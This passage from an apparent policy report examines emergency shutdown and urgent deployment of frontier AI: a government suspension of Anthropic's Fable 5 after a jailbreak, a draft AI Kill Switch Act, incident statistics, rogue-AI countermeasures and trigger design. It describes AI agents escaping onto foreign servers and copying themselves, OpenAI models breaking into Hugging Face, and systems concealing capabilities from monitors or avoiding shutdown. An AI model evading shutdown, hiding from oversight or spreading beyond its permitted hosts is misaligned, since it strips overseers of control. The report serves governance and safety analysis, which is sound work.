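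Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic argued that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source familiar with the company told Fortune that there had been no earlier warning of a national security threat.

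The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic doesn't deny that it argued instead of withdrawing the model, and an official with a deadline in mind may see that as refusing. It is harder to establish whether the company had a real warning before 1 p.m., since both accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources.

The published evidence about the danger favours Anthropic. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. The government has not published a finding that would let outsiders check its position.

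The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to receive Mythos, and officials suspected one of them of having links to China.

The legal basis is also uncertain, because the directive remains unpublished. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. He considers the authority plausible, but notes that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers and that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. Charlie Bullock of the research group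 LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### What a prior agreement could have changed

An agreement could have helped most by listing measures short of withdrawal. Officials were worried about one technique that gave access to one kind of ability. Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to an older model for the weekend while both sides studied Amazon's report. Fable 5 already sent requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when its classifiers blocked them. A filter by subject works the same way for every user, so it would not have required knowing anyone's nationality. Officials had just seen one filter fail and might have rejected another, but they would have had the option to consider at 1 p.m.

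An agreement could also have provided for notice to other countries. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, and Nolan quotes French politicians who concluded that a dependent country can be "unplugged". Even an hour's notice to allied governments would have let some users move to another model. In June, the administration and Anthropic knew by early afternoon that a shutdown was possible, but customers found out only that night.

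The dispute about severity would have remained. After the suspension Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
2. how many different offensive tasks it works for
3. how little effort an attack then needs
4. how easily someone could find the technique

On the first point, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on Anthropic's tests. Sacks, who spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", would presumably score it high. A shared scale narrows the argument to something testers can check, but the parties would still have to agree on a tester who can answer within hours. Anthropic now promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as a jailbreak of the worst class is confirmed, but its proposal doesn't settle who must confirm it.

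It's also unclear whether the government would have signed such an agreement. It believed it could already order the shutdown without Anthropic's consent. An agreement would mainly have limited how the government used that power, by requiring evidence, a set procedure and a way to restore the model. Anthropic wants such limits and accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process. An administration that has just taken a model offline in nine hours has less reason to want them, unless it cares how quickly the next developer cooperates.

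### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In most recorded cases of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system. Perez took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models first excluded incidents where AI was not central to the harm, which left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, from an automatic cutoff to a court order, or, if nothing had, whether a stop would have been possible.

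In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents, there was no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez found that informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, mostly lacked a person with legal authority to intervene. Somebody had a practical way to do so, but no one had a clear right to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing.

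If a cloud host can disconnect a system but isn't sure it's allowed to, a signed standing agreement can solve the problem. But consent doesn't help if nobody has built a way to stop the system, so an agreement about agents would also need to require the parties to build and test ways to stop them.

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so it may omit systems that engineers quietly switched off in time. The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but about whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, the second figure falls to 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez points out that this correction can look too harsh when most cases fall into one category, and he resolved the disagreements using rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set. Even so, the split between legal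 and technical gaps remains uncertain because it depends on the feasibility judgement, on which the models agreed less often.

There are few agentic cases, and Perez's definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. This may help explain why he also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. A regulator can suspend a driverless taxi company's permit, as California did with Cruise in 2023, but no one issues permits to the agents in case A.

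### Powers to order a stop

Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None of the developers' safety frameworks he examined provides for halting a model that is already running.

**European Union.** The EU has the broadest powers. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Because the Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, the article is better suited to a risk that emerges over weeks of evaluation than to one that emerges suddenly outside working hours. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, other articles will require those systems to have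 a stop button or similar control, and the organisations using them to suspend use when they have reason to see a risk. According to Perez, these articles don't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may run again.

**South Korea.** The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez notes that it operates only when a government agency requests it. The developer in case A could stop its own service in Korea, but could not itself use this provision to make a Korean host act.

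**United States.** The federal government has no dedicated power to order an emergency AI shutdown, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't create one. The leading proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' draft covers hosted systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Operators would have to keep the ability to stop these systems, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts.

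The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate stop after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of what it can do, or is doing, from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

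The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the stop would remain in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

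Read literally, the draft wouldn't have authorised the June suspension. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give answers it should have withheld, but the model didn't sabotage anything, and the draft excludes events during structured testing. That exclusion might also make it unclear whether the draft covers the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. Case A would probably count as loss of control, since a business customer's ordinary account put the agents abroad, but the order would apply only to the developer and not to a foreign host.

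In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October, Perez reported that there was still no federal law on stopping AI systems.

### Stopping in the right order

When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, any sales tool or programming environment that called it could stop working. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to affected businesses, singles out products that adopt the newest model automatically. Their owners might have depended on Fable 5 for three days without having chosen it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, but the firm warned clients to check data rules, promises to customers and their own validation procedures before switching. Those checks may take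 longer than a hospital can go without a working model.

Some of the damage from a shutdown can also continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

A shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. In July 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. With the locomotive off, the air brakes lost pressure over the following hours, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

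Chemical plants face this problem every day, because cutting the power in mid-reaction can release the very gas that the operators are trying to contain. They use a *sequenced shutdown*, in which trained staff and automatic systems bring the plant to a safe state in a fixed order. An AI agent can leave similar loose ends. If it stops halfway through moving patient records between two databases, neither database may be complete. For a hosted agent service, the order might be:

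1. Revoke the credentials and block the functions that are doing the harm.
2. Save the weights, the logs and a list of unfinished tasks.
3. Warn users who depend on the service, and move critical ones to a backup or an older model.
4. Finish or cancel the remaining tasks, then close access.

The draft AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring operators to be able to slow a system down, disable a single capability, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

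Shutting down in sequence takes time, which a capable agent could use to copy itself. That risk is a good reason to stop the harmful functions first and accept some breakage there, but it doesn't justify cutting off everyone else in the same minute. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could complete their next planned landing. In case A, the developer could freeze the suspect customer's agents within seconds and give its other customers an hour, if it has no sign of the same behaviour in their accounts.

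### What must be true before a restart

Aviation regulators have also worked out how to end a grounding. The 737 MAX stayed on the ground until November 2020, when the regulator lifted the ban and issued a directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The regulator had taken the same approach in 2013 with the Boeing 787, whose batteries had failed. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Both orders made the return depend on proof that the owner had dealt with the hazard, rather than on a set date or the end of the accident investigation.

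Restart conditions for AI need a more careful definition of proof, because a developer can't show that a model will never misbehave. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relate, officials at first wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible for any current model, so requiring it before a restart would have amounted to a permanent ban. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic dealt with a much narrower problem, the technique in Amazon's report.

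An agreement made before the emergency should therefore specify:

- the fault that the developer must correct, in terms narrow enough to test
- who runs the tests, and how often the correction must work
- who decides on the restart, and by when they must answer
- which users return first, and what would halt the system again
- what happens if the order simply runs on

Under the US Clean Air Act, an emergency order that the environmental regulator issues on its own authority lasts at most sixty days. A similar limit for AI would require the authority that ordered a shutdown to renew the order with fresh evidence or let it lapse. If a system may have copied its own weights abroad, the parties might prefer the opposite default, keeping it off until someone proves that the copies are gone. That is hard to prove, so they would have to accept weaker evidence, such as written confirmation from every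 host on the list and a month in which no new copy appears.

The restart could also happen in stages, as it did in June, when selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable 5. In case A, the developer might first reopen the chat service, which takes no actions on other computers. It might then restore the agents' access to outside accounts only after testers have tried and failed to repeat the escape.

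## Urgent deployment

A deployment is urgent when some harm is happening or about to start, the new system could reduce it, and waiting would make the result worse. The developer that wants to release the system is often best placed to judge whether these conditions are met, but it may also have the most to gain from deciding that they are.

### Telling urgency from haste

A simple test is to ask what would happen to other people if the release came a day later. In case B, attackers would fairly clearly get into more servers overnight. But the effect of a delay also depends on other people's work, not only on the AI system. If the hospital's staff can't install anything before Monday, releasing the system on Friday instead of Sunday doesn't help that hospital.

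A developer that launches a week after its rival may lose customers, but that loss falls on the developer and gives nobody else a reason to give up their say in the deployment. Military urgency is harder to classify, because a government may sincerely believe that a rival's lead endangers its citizens. A delay of hours can matter during an attack on the power grid, but not when a government has only a general wish to stay ahead, since nothing in particular happens if the system is released on Tuesday rather than Monday.

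In practice the motives overlap. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced early access to a powerful model for selected defenders, argued both that defenders had to act at once and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive weighed more, but they can check whether a delay would have mattered.

Three kinds of deployment could pass the test. A developer might give defenders early access to a capable system, a government might change other people's machines to protect them, or either might use one AI system against another that is out of control.

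### Early access for chosen defenders

The model in Project Glasswing was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided against a general release. On 7 April 2026 it announced that selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered the model only as a hosted service.

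The announcement named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them. The named partners include Google, which competes with Anthropic, but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

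Before the announcement, Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. Its posts about the project don't mention telling any other government in advance, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model by May. The posts also don't include what foreign governments or excluded companies thought of the selection. Excluded companies would have had a plausible complaint, because they had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they used. US officials were also worried about one intended recipient's suspected links to China before the June suspension.

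The programme soon became more international. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government. The new members included power, water and healthcare providers, and all new members had to meet security requirements before getting access.

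Anthropic reported on 22 May, in its first update on the project, that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

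Those totals come from Anthropic and its partners, but outsiders checked part of a separate search. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. If the unchecked reports are similar, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

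Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75, or 14%. This understates their progress, because most reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But the average patch took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards. If that forecast is roughly right, delaying early access by six months would have wasted most of the defenders' head start. A two-day delay would have done very little harm, since the maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. So there was time to consult foreign governments about the list, even if there wasn't time to negotiate a treaty.

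Early access could become urgent within hours in a case like B, where attackers are already using the flaw. Deciding whom to trust would then be the slow part, but developers can do that beforehand. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced a programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals, and it is moving Glasswing's members to one of them. A standing agreement could build on such a programme by naming the kinds of emergency in which vetted defenders get a stronger model at once. But the defenders' consent wouldn't cover the people they protect. A bank, for example, may accept a new tool for its own network, but it can't agree to changes on its customers' computers.

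### Changing other people's machines

Early in 2021, hackers used zero-day flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that organisations can run on their own servers, to install *web shells*. A web shell is a small script that lets someone control a server remotely. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. Many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds remained on servers in the United States at the end of the month.

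On 13 April the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed the remaining shells of one early hacking group. A magistrate in Houston had authorised the operation, according to The Washington Times (2021). The FBI copied the shells, then sent a command through each one that made the server delete the shell. The command named the exact file, so it would not affect anything else on the server.

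The FBI (2021) warned in a notice that the operation had not patched Exchange or removed any other hacking tools. An owner who did nothing more could be hacked again through the same flaw.

According to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*, the FBI removed the web shells with a court's permission instead of the owners' consent, and without telling the owners first. Afterwards, it tried to notify them by email if it could find a public address. Otherwise, it asked the owner's internet provider or a similar company to pass on the message.

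The operation is an imperfect model for case B because it was much easier to justify. Owners had had six weeks to act after Microsoft's disclosure. The FBI knew which file it would delete, and hardly any owner would want to keep a hacker's back door. In case B, the attack is hours old, and the AI system writes a new repair that might stop a hospital's records program from working.

The FBI also stayed inside the United States, although hackers were attacking Exchange servers worldwide. A magistrate in Houston can't consent for a hospital in Munich or for the German government. To do the same thing abroad, the FBI would need each country's consent, which a standing agreement could provide. The easiest version to sign would cover deleting identified malicious files after a set period and giving the owner a copy. Installing patches would require the owner to enrol first.

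### Setting one AI system on another

Using one AI system to hunt another is still only a proposal. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of the US research organisation RAND, considers an AI system that has escaped control, spread around the world and begun to threaten a catastrophe. It examines responses that the United States could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: high-altitude nuclear explosions to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and two kinds of AI tool.

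One is *digital vermin*, software that would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. It would have to break into machines and keep modifying itself to survive. Vermeer would prefer it to have a kill switch but treats this as optional, partly because the rogue system might find and use the switch.

The other is a *hunter/killer AI*, which would enter the machines where the rogue system is running and remove it. Vermeer thinks it would need to be strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and he isn't sure one system can do both. Restrictions that keep it controllable may make it too weak. But its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might be limited to whatever computing power it could find on machines it had broken into.

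Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also calls such tools hypothetical and doubts that they belong at the start of a response, because they can't immediately cut a rogue system off from the computers, networks and power it depends on. He would contain the system by cutting those off more directly and use a hunter/killer AI, if at all, to clear out what remained, such as dormant copies hidden on people's devices.

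If Gruetzemacher is right about the order, these tools are less urgent than their purpose suggests. Once the rogue system is contained, governments have some time to decide what to release against it, although containment may itself do harm for as long as it lasts. Gruetzemacher is inconsistent about how serious a step using countermeasure AI would be. His ladder of responses puts it on the lowest rung, with closer monitoring and the isolation of individual systems, but a footnote puts it one rung higher, with restrictions on critical infrastructure. This would matter in an agreement, because he wants higher levels of authority to approve higher rungs.

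The two papers aren't wholly independent, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's, and neither reports an experiment. They give no basis for standing consent to a hunter/killer AI. A government that signed would admit a self-spreading program to its networks without knowing what the program could do or whether anyone could recall it. Vermeer concludes, more practically, that partners should coordinate before a crisis so they can act quickly together, which would be useful even if nobody ever builds such a program.

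### The unilateralist's curse

So far only one actor has wanted to deploy. Suppose instead that in case B five developers each have a system they are free to release on their own. Releasing any of these systems would do more harm than good. Four developers see this and hold back, but the fifth misreads its tests and releases its system. The fifth developer's good intentions and the others' caution don't prevent the harm.

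When several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The name comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winner is the person who thought the item was worth most. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that by everyone else's estimate the winner may have paid too much.

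Suppose each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly favouring a harmful release. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With five actors who each have a 10% chance of being wrong, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Requiring more than one actor to agree is the obvious remedy, but it can also block a release that would help. If five actors each have an independent 90% chance of recognising a good release, a unanimity rule will block it 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the article, illustrates this error with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. He stayed because one giantess refused.

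| How many of the five must agree | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

In this example, asking for a second opinion removes most of the danger and blocks hardly any good releases. Requiring a majority prevents even more harmful releases. But the table leaves out the time it takes to get an answer. If only one actor is awake, a rule that requires three to agree will block a good release, however sound the actors' judgement is.

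The 10% error rate is also invented, and engineers working through the night on incomplete evidence may do worse. If each actor were wrong 30% of the time, a harmful release would go ahead 83% of the time if any one actor could approve it alone, and 16% of the time if three had to agree.

Whether a standing agreement reduces the unilateralist's curse depends on who it allows to act. If it designates one actor and the other four promise to hold back, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41% to 10%. If all five agree that any of them may act after giving notice, without the others' consent, the chance stays at 41%.

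Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor that can't reach anyone else should ask what the release would be worth if every other actor were less optimistic. In one of their examples, the possible values of an action are spread evenly around zero and the actors' errors are about as large as those values. If only one actor can take the action, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero, but if four can, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. Few people could do this calculation accurately during an attack, but an agreement could set a higher standard of evidence for anyone acting alone.

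These figures all assume that the actors make mistakes independently, but they may not, since developers read the same warnings and use similar tests. If all five rely on one faulty test and therefore always reach the same verdict, a harmful release goes ahead 10% of the time, however many of them must agree. This is better than independent judgement if any one of them can act alone (10% instead of 41%) but worse if three must agree (10% instead of 0.9%). If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, the figures are about 25% when one can act alone and 5% when three must agree. A second signature is therefore much more useful if the second person has looked at different evidence.

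*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on an online forum, raises the fair objection that acting without waiting for agreement has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they aren't sure that the world would have been better if everyone had followed it. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have helped mainly because past societies were too deferential.

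Their other difficult case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, while many members of the public might have voted for it, so the result depends on who gets a vote. In case B, five developers could agree unanimously to enter hospital servers without hearing from any hospital.

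### Is shutdown safer to agree to in advance?

Four claims, each partly true, make it seem natural to give standing consent to shutdowns but insist on case-by-case consent for deployments. A developer can restart a stopped system but may not be able to recall a released one. Stopping a system gives nobody a new ability. A shutdown mainly affects the developer's own customers, whereas a deployment can reach people who never dealt with the developer. A developer also has good reasons to exaggerate the need for a release, but few to exaggerate the need to turn off its own product.

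An ordinary shutdown can be reversed, unlike the publication of a model's weights, but restarting a system doesn't undo what happened while it was off. Gruetzemacher separates *circuit-breakers*, which trip automatically and reset quickly, from *escalatory measures*, which stay in force until someone verifies that the danger has passed. His most extreme escalatory measures include cutting off power and production, which he expects to disrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people. No party should agree to measures this severe on notice alone merely because they are shutdowns.

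The curse also applies to stopping a system. If any of five authorities can halt a system, and each independently mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one 10% of the time, a safe system will be halted 41% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable for a ten-minute pause of a chat service, but it wouldn't be for halting a system that runs a power grid.

The argument about new abilities is stronger, because even a well-meant repair may teach someone how to attack a hospital, while closing a service doesn't. In 2021, other hacking groups began to exploit the Microsoft Exchange flaws after news of them and the patch came out. A repair system that protects half the world's servers could similarly show attackers how to enter the other half. Keeping the model hosted reduces this risk, but an attacker could still steal a trusted user's account or a list of unrepaired flaws.

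Urgent deployments differ in how much they could help attackers. Deleting a web shell gives attackers no new ability. If rivals will soon have the same ability as a model, as Anthropic predicted, holding the model back only delays that ability's spread. The expected spread makes early access more valuable for defenders, but it is a weak reason to publish the weights.

A deployment in someone else's network affects third parties who had no say. A shutdown can too, because it may take a tool away from the people protecting them. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A shutdown that day might have let the transfer go through. In case B, suppose a thousand hospitals are already using the repair system when its developer finds an unrelated fault and shuts it down everywhere. The attackers would keep working, and each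 hospital would have to find another defence in the middle of the attack. Standing consent to such a shutdown should at least exempt defenders who are under attack, unless the fault puts them in greater danger than the attackers do.

The incentive to claim urgency depends on who pays. A developer that stops its own service loses money every hour, so others can take its alarm fairly seriously. A government that orders a stop loses much less and may have a quarrel with the company. A rival might gain customers from the shutdown. If an agreement lets a government or a rival start a shutdown, they have as much reason to exaggerate as a developer with a product to launch. An urgent deployment can also cost the developer money, for instance if it must provide the system free during the emergency and pay for any damage. Anthropic offered Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in free use but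 also set a price for later use, so the offer was mixed evidence of urgency.

A narrow deployment can therefore be a better candidate for standing consent than a broad shutdown. Suppose a hospital has enrolled its booking server for emergency repairs. The system may install only a patch that hospital staff have tested on a copy of the server. It saves the old version first, and anyone on duty can restore that version within five minutes. The model stays with its developer, which earns nothing from the repair. The hospital can understand what it is agreeing to and undo the repair if it goes wrong. It would have much less reason to sign a clause that lets a foreign government switch off every AI service it uses.

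## Triggers and the cost of waiting

A hospital that enrols its booking server for emergency repairs still has to agree on what must happen before the repair system may start. If the agreement refers only to "a serious cyberattack", the developer will decide during the emergency what counts as serious, and the hospital may have agreed to more than it realised. If it requires proof that attackers are already inside the server, the repair will usually come too late.

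### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger that people can apply at two in the morning has five parts:

- an event that someone can observe while it's happening
- a threshold, which fixes how much of it is enough
- a standard of evidence, which fixes how sure the actor must be
- a certifier, who confirms that the evidence meets the standard
- an expiry, after which the permission lapses unless someone certifies it again

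In case A, the event could be the developer's agents running on machines that the customer never registered. The parties might set the threshold at ten machines and require two records, one from the developer's access logs and one from a cloud host. The developer's duty officer could certify the event, and the permission to disconnect servers could lapse after 48 hours. In case B, the event could be attacks on at least three unrelated organisations through a flaw that the enrolled server also has. A national cybersecurity agency could certify the event, and the permission would end once the software's maker published its own patch.

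Defining the triggering event by the harm it does is unreliable, even though harm is easy to recognise. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. By these criteria, five needed international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three needed neither. They also identified a weakness in existing law. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, mostly require harm before a reporting duty begins. On their reading of SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer that detects a theft can't see what the thief does with the weights, so it may not know whether the duty applies.

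Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate three kinds of event whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of the developer's control. The World Health Organization's rules treat a case of smallpox in much the same way. Gomez and colleagues defend such early triggers when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Case A clearly meets the first and third conditions, but whether it meets the second depends on whether the weights got out.

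They also group small incidents that share a root cause. One agent on an unfamiliar server may be there because of a configuration error, but three hundred that arrived through the same customer account probably aren't. A trigger that counts each server separately would miss the shared cause.

Their evidence is limited because they tested their own framework, using a walkthrough in which other assessors might have judged differently. Their criteria also cover only when other countries should pay attention, and standing consent to disconnect or alter machines should require more.

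### Measured triggers and triggers of judgement

Anyone with the logs should reach the same answer about whether a measured trigger, such as "more than ten unregistered machines", has been met. A trigger that depends on judgement, such as "a serious threat to national security", can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, but two honest people may disagree about whether it has been met.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms set measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. By contrast, one category of serious incident in the AI Act is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer can't identify from measurements alone. Precise thresholds can also be unhelpful. SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed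 or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a bad breach affecting 10,000 users could fall below both.

Technical language doesn't settle the matter either. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

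After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders asked whether the models had reached the company's threshold. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought that on a plain reading they had. But Johnson also thought the wording might require a more severe class of exploit than the agents had used, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. OpenAI had to interpret the threshold itself, even though it would have to stop work if the threshold had been reached.

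In August OpenAI applied a lower standard of evidence to a different model, Astra, which took no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September, 25 days later. An agreement that takes effect when a developer can't rule something out will start sooner than one that waits for a finding, but it will also produce more false alarms. The parties should write down which standard they mean, and they can use both. For example, they might put the contact list on call when a developer can't rule something out, but require a confirmed finding before anyone touches a foreign machine.

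### If-then commitments

Developers have been writing triggers for their own conduct since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. His main example of X, which he called a *tripwire*, was the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who disagreed about when such a model would arrive could still agree on what should happen if it did.

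Testing whether a model had reached the tripwire was the difficult part. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could produce a weapon with it, but nobody could run that experiment responsibly. Developers mostly used easier tests instead, reasoning that a model that fails an easy test can't pass the hard one. Karnofsky also wanted a buffer, so that precautions would begin before a model reached the tripwire.

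The buffer proved hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy set one at a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company conceded that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence and dropped the number. By February 2026 it was reporting that ruling out its threshold for AI that automates AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

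The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The research threshold now depends partly on whether automation has doubled the speed of AI progress, and the company admits that this has been hard to turn into a working definition.

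The promised response has also changed. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy included a commitment to pause. Under the current one, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic reasons that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. That is a serious argument, but the policy this produces has a trigger that depends on what rivals are doing, which outsiders would find very hard to check in an emergency.

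OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

These commitments were designed for decisions that take weeks and concern models the developer still controls. They make poor emergency triggers, but they could determine which systems a standing agreement covers. For example, once a developer can't rule out the Critical level for a model, the agreement could require the developer to register an emergency contact and show that it can stop the model's agents.

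### Warning levels and emergency phases

A graded scale avoids forcing every warning into a yes or a no. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows one from intelligence work. It lists seven indicators, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission, and then sets out levels according to where they appear:

| Level | What observers have seen |
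|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
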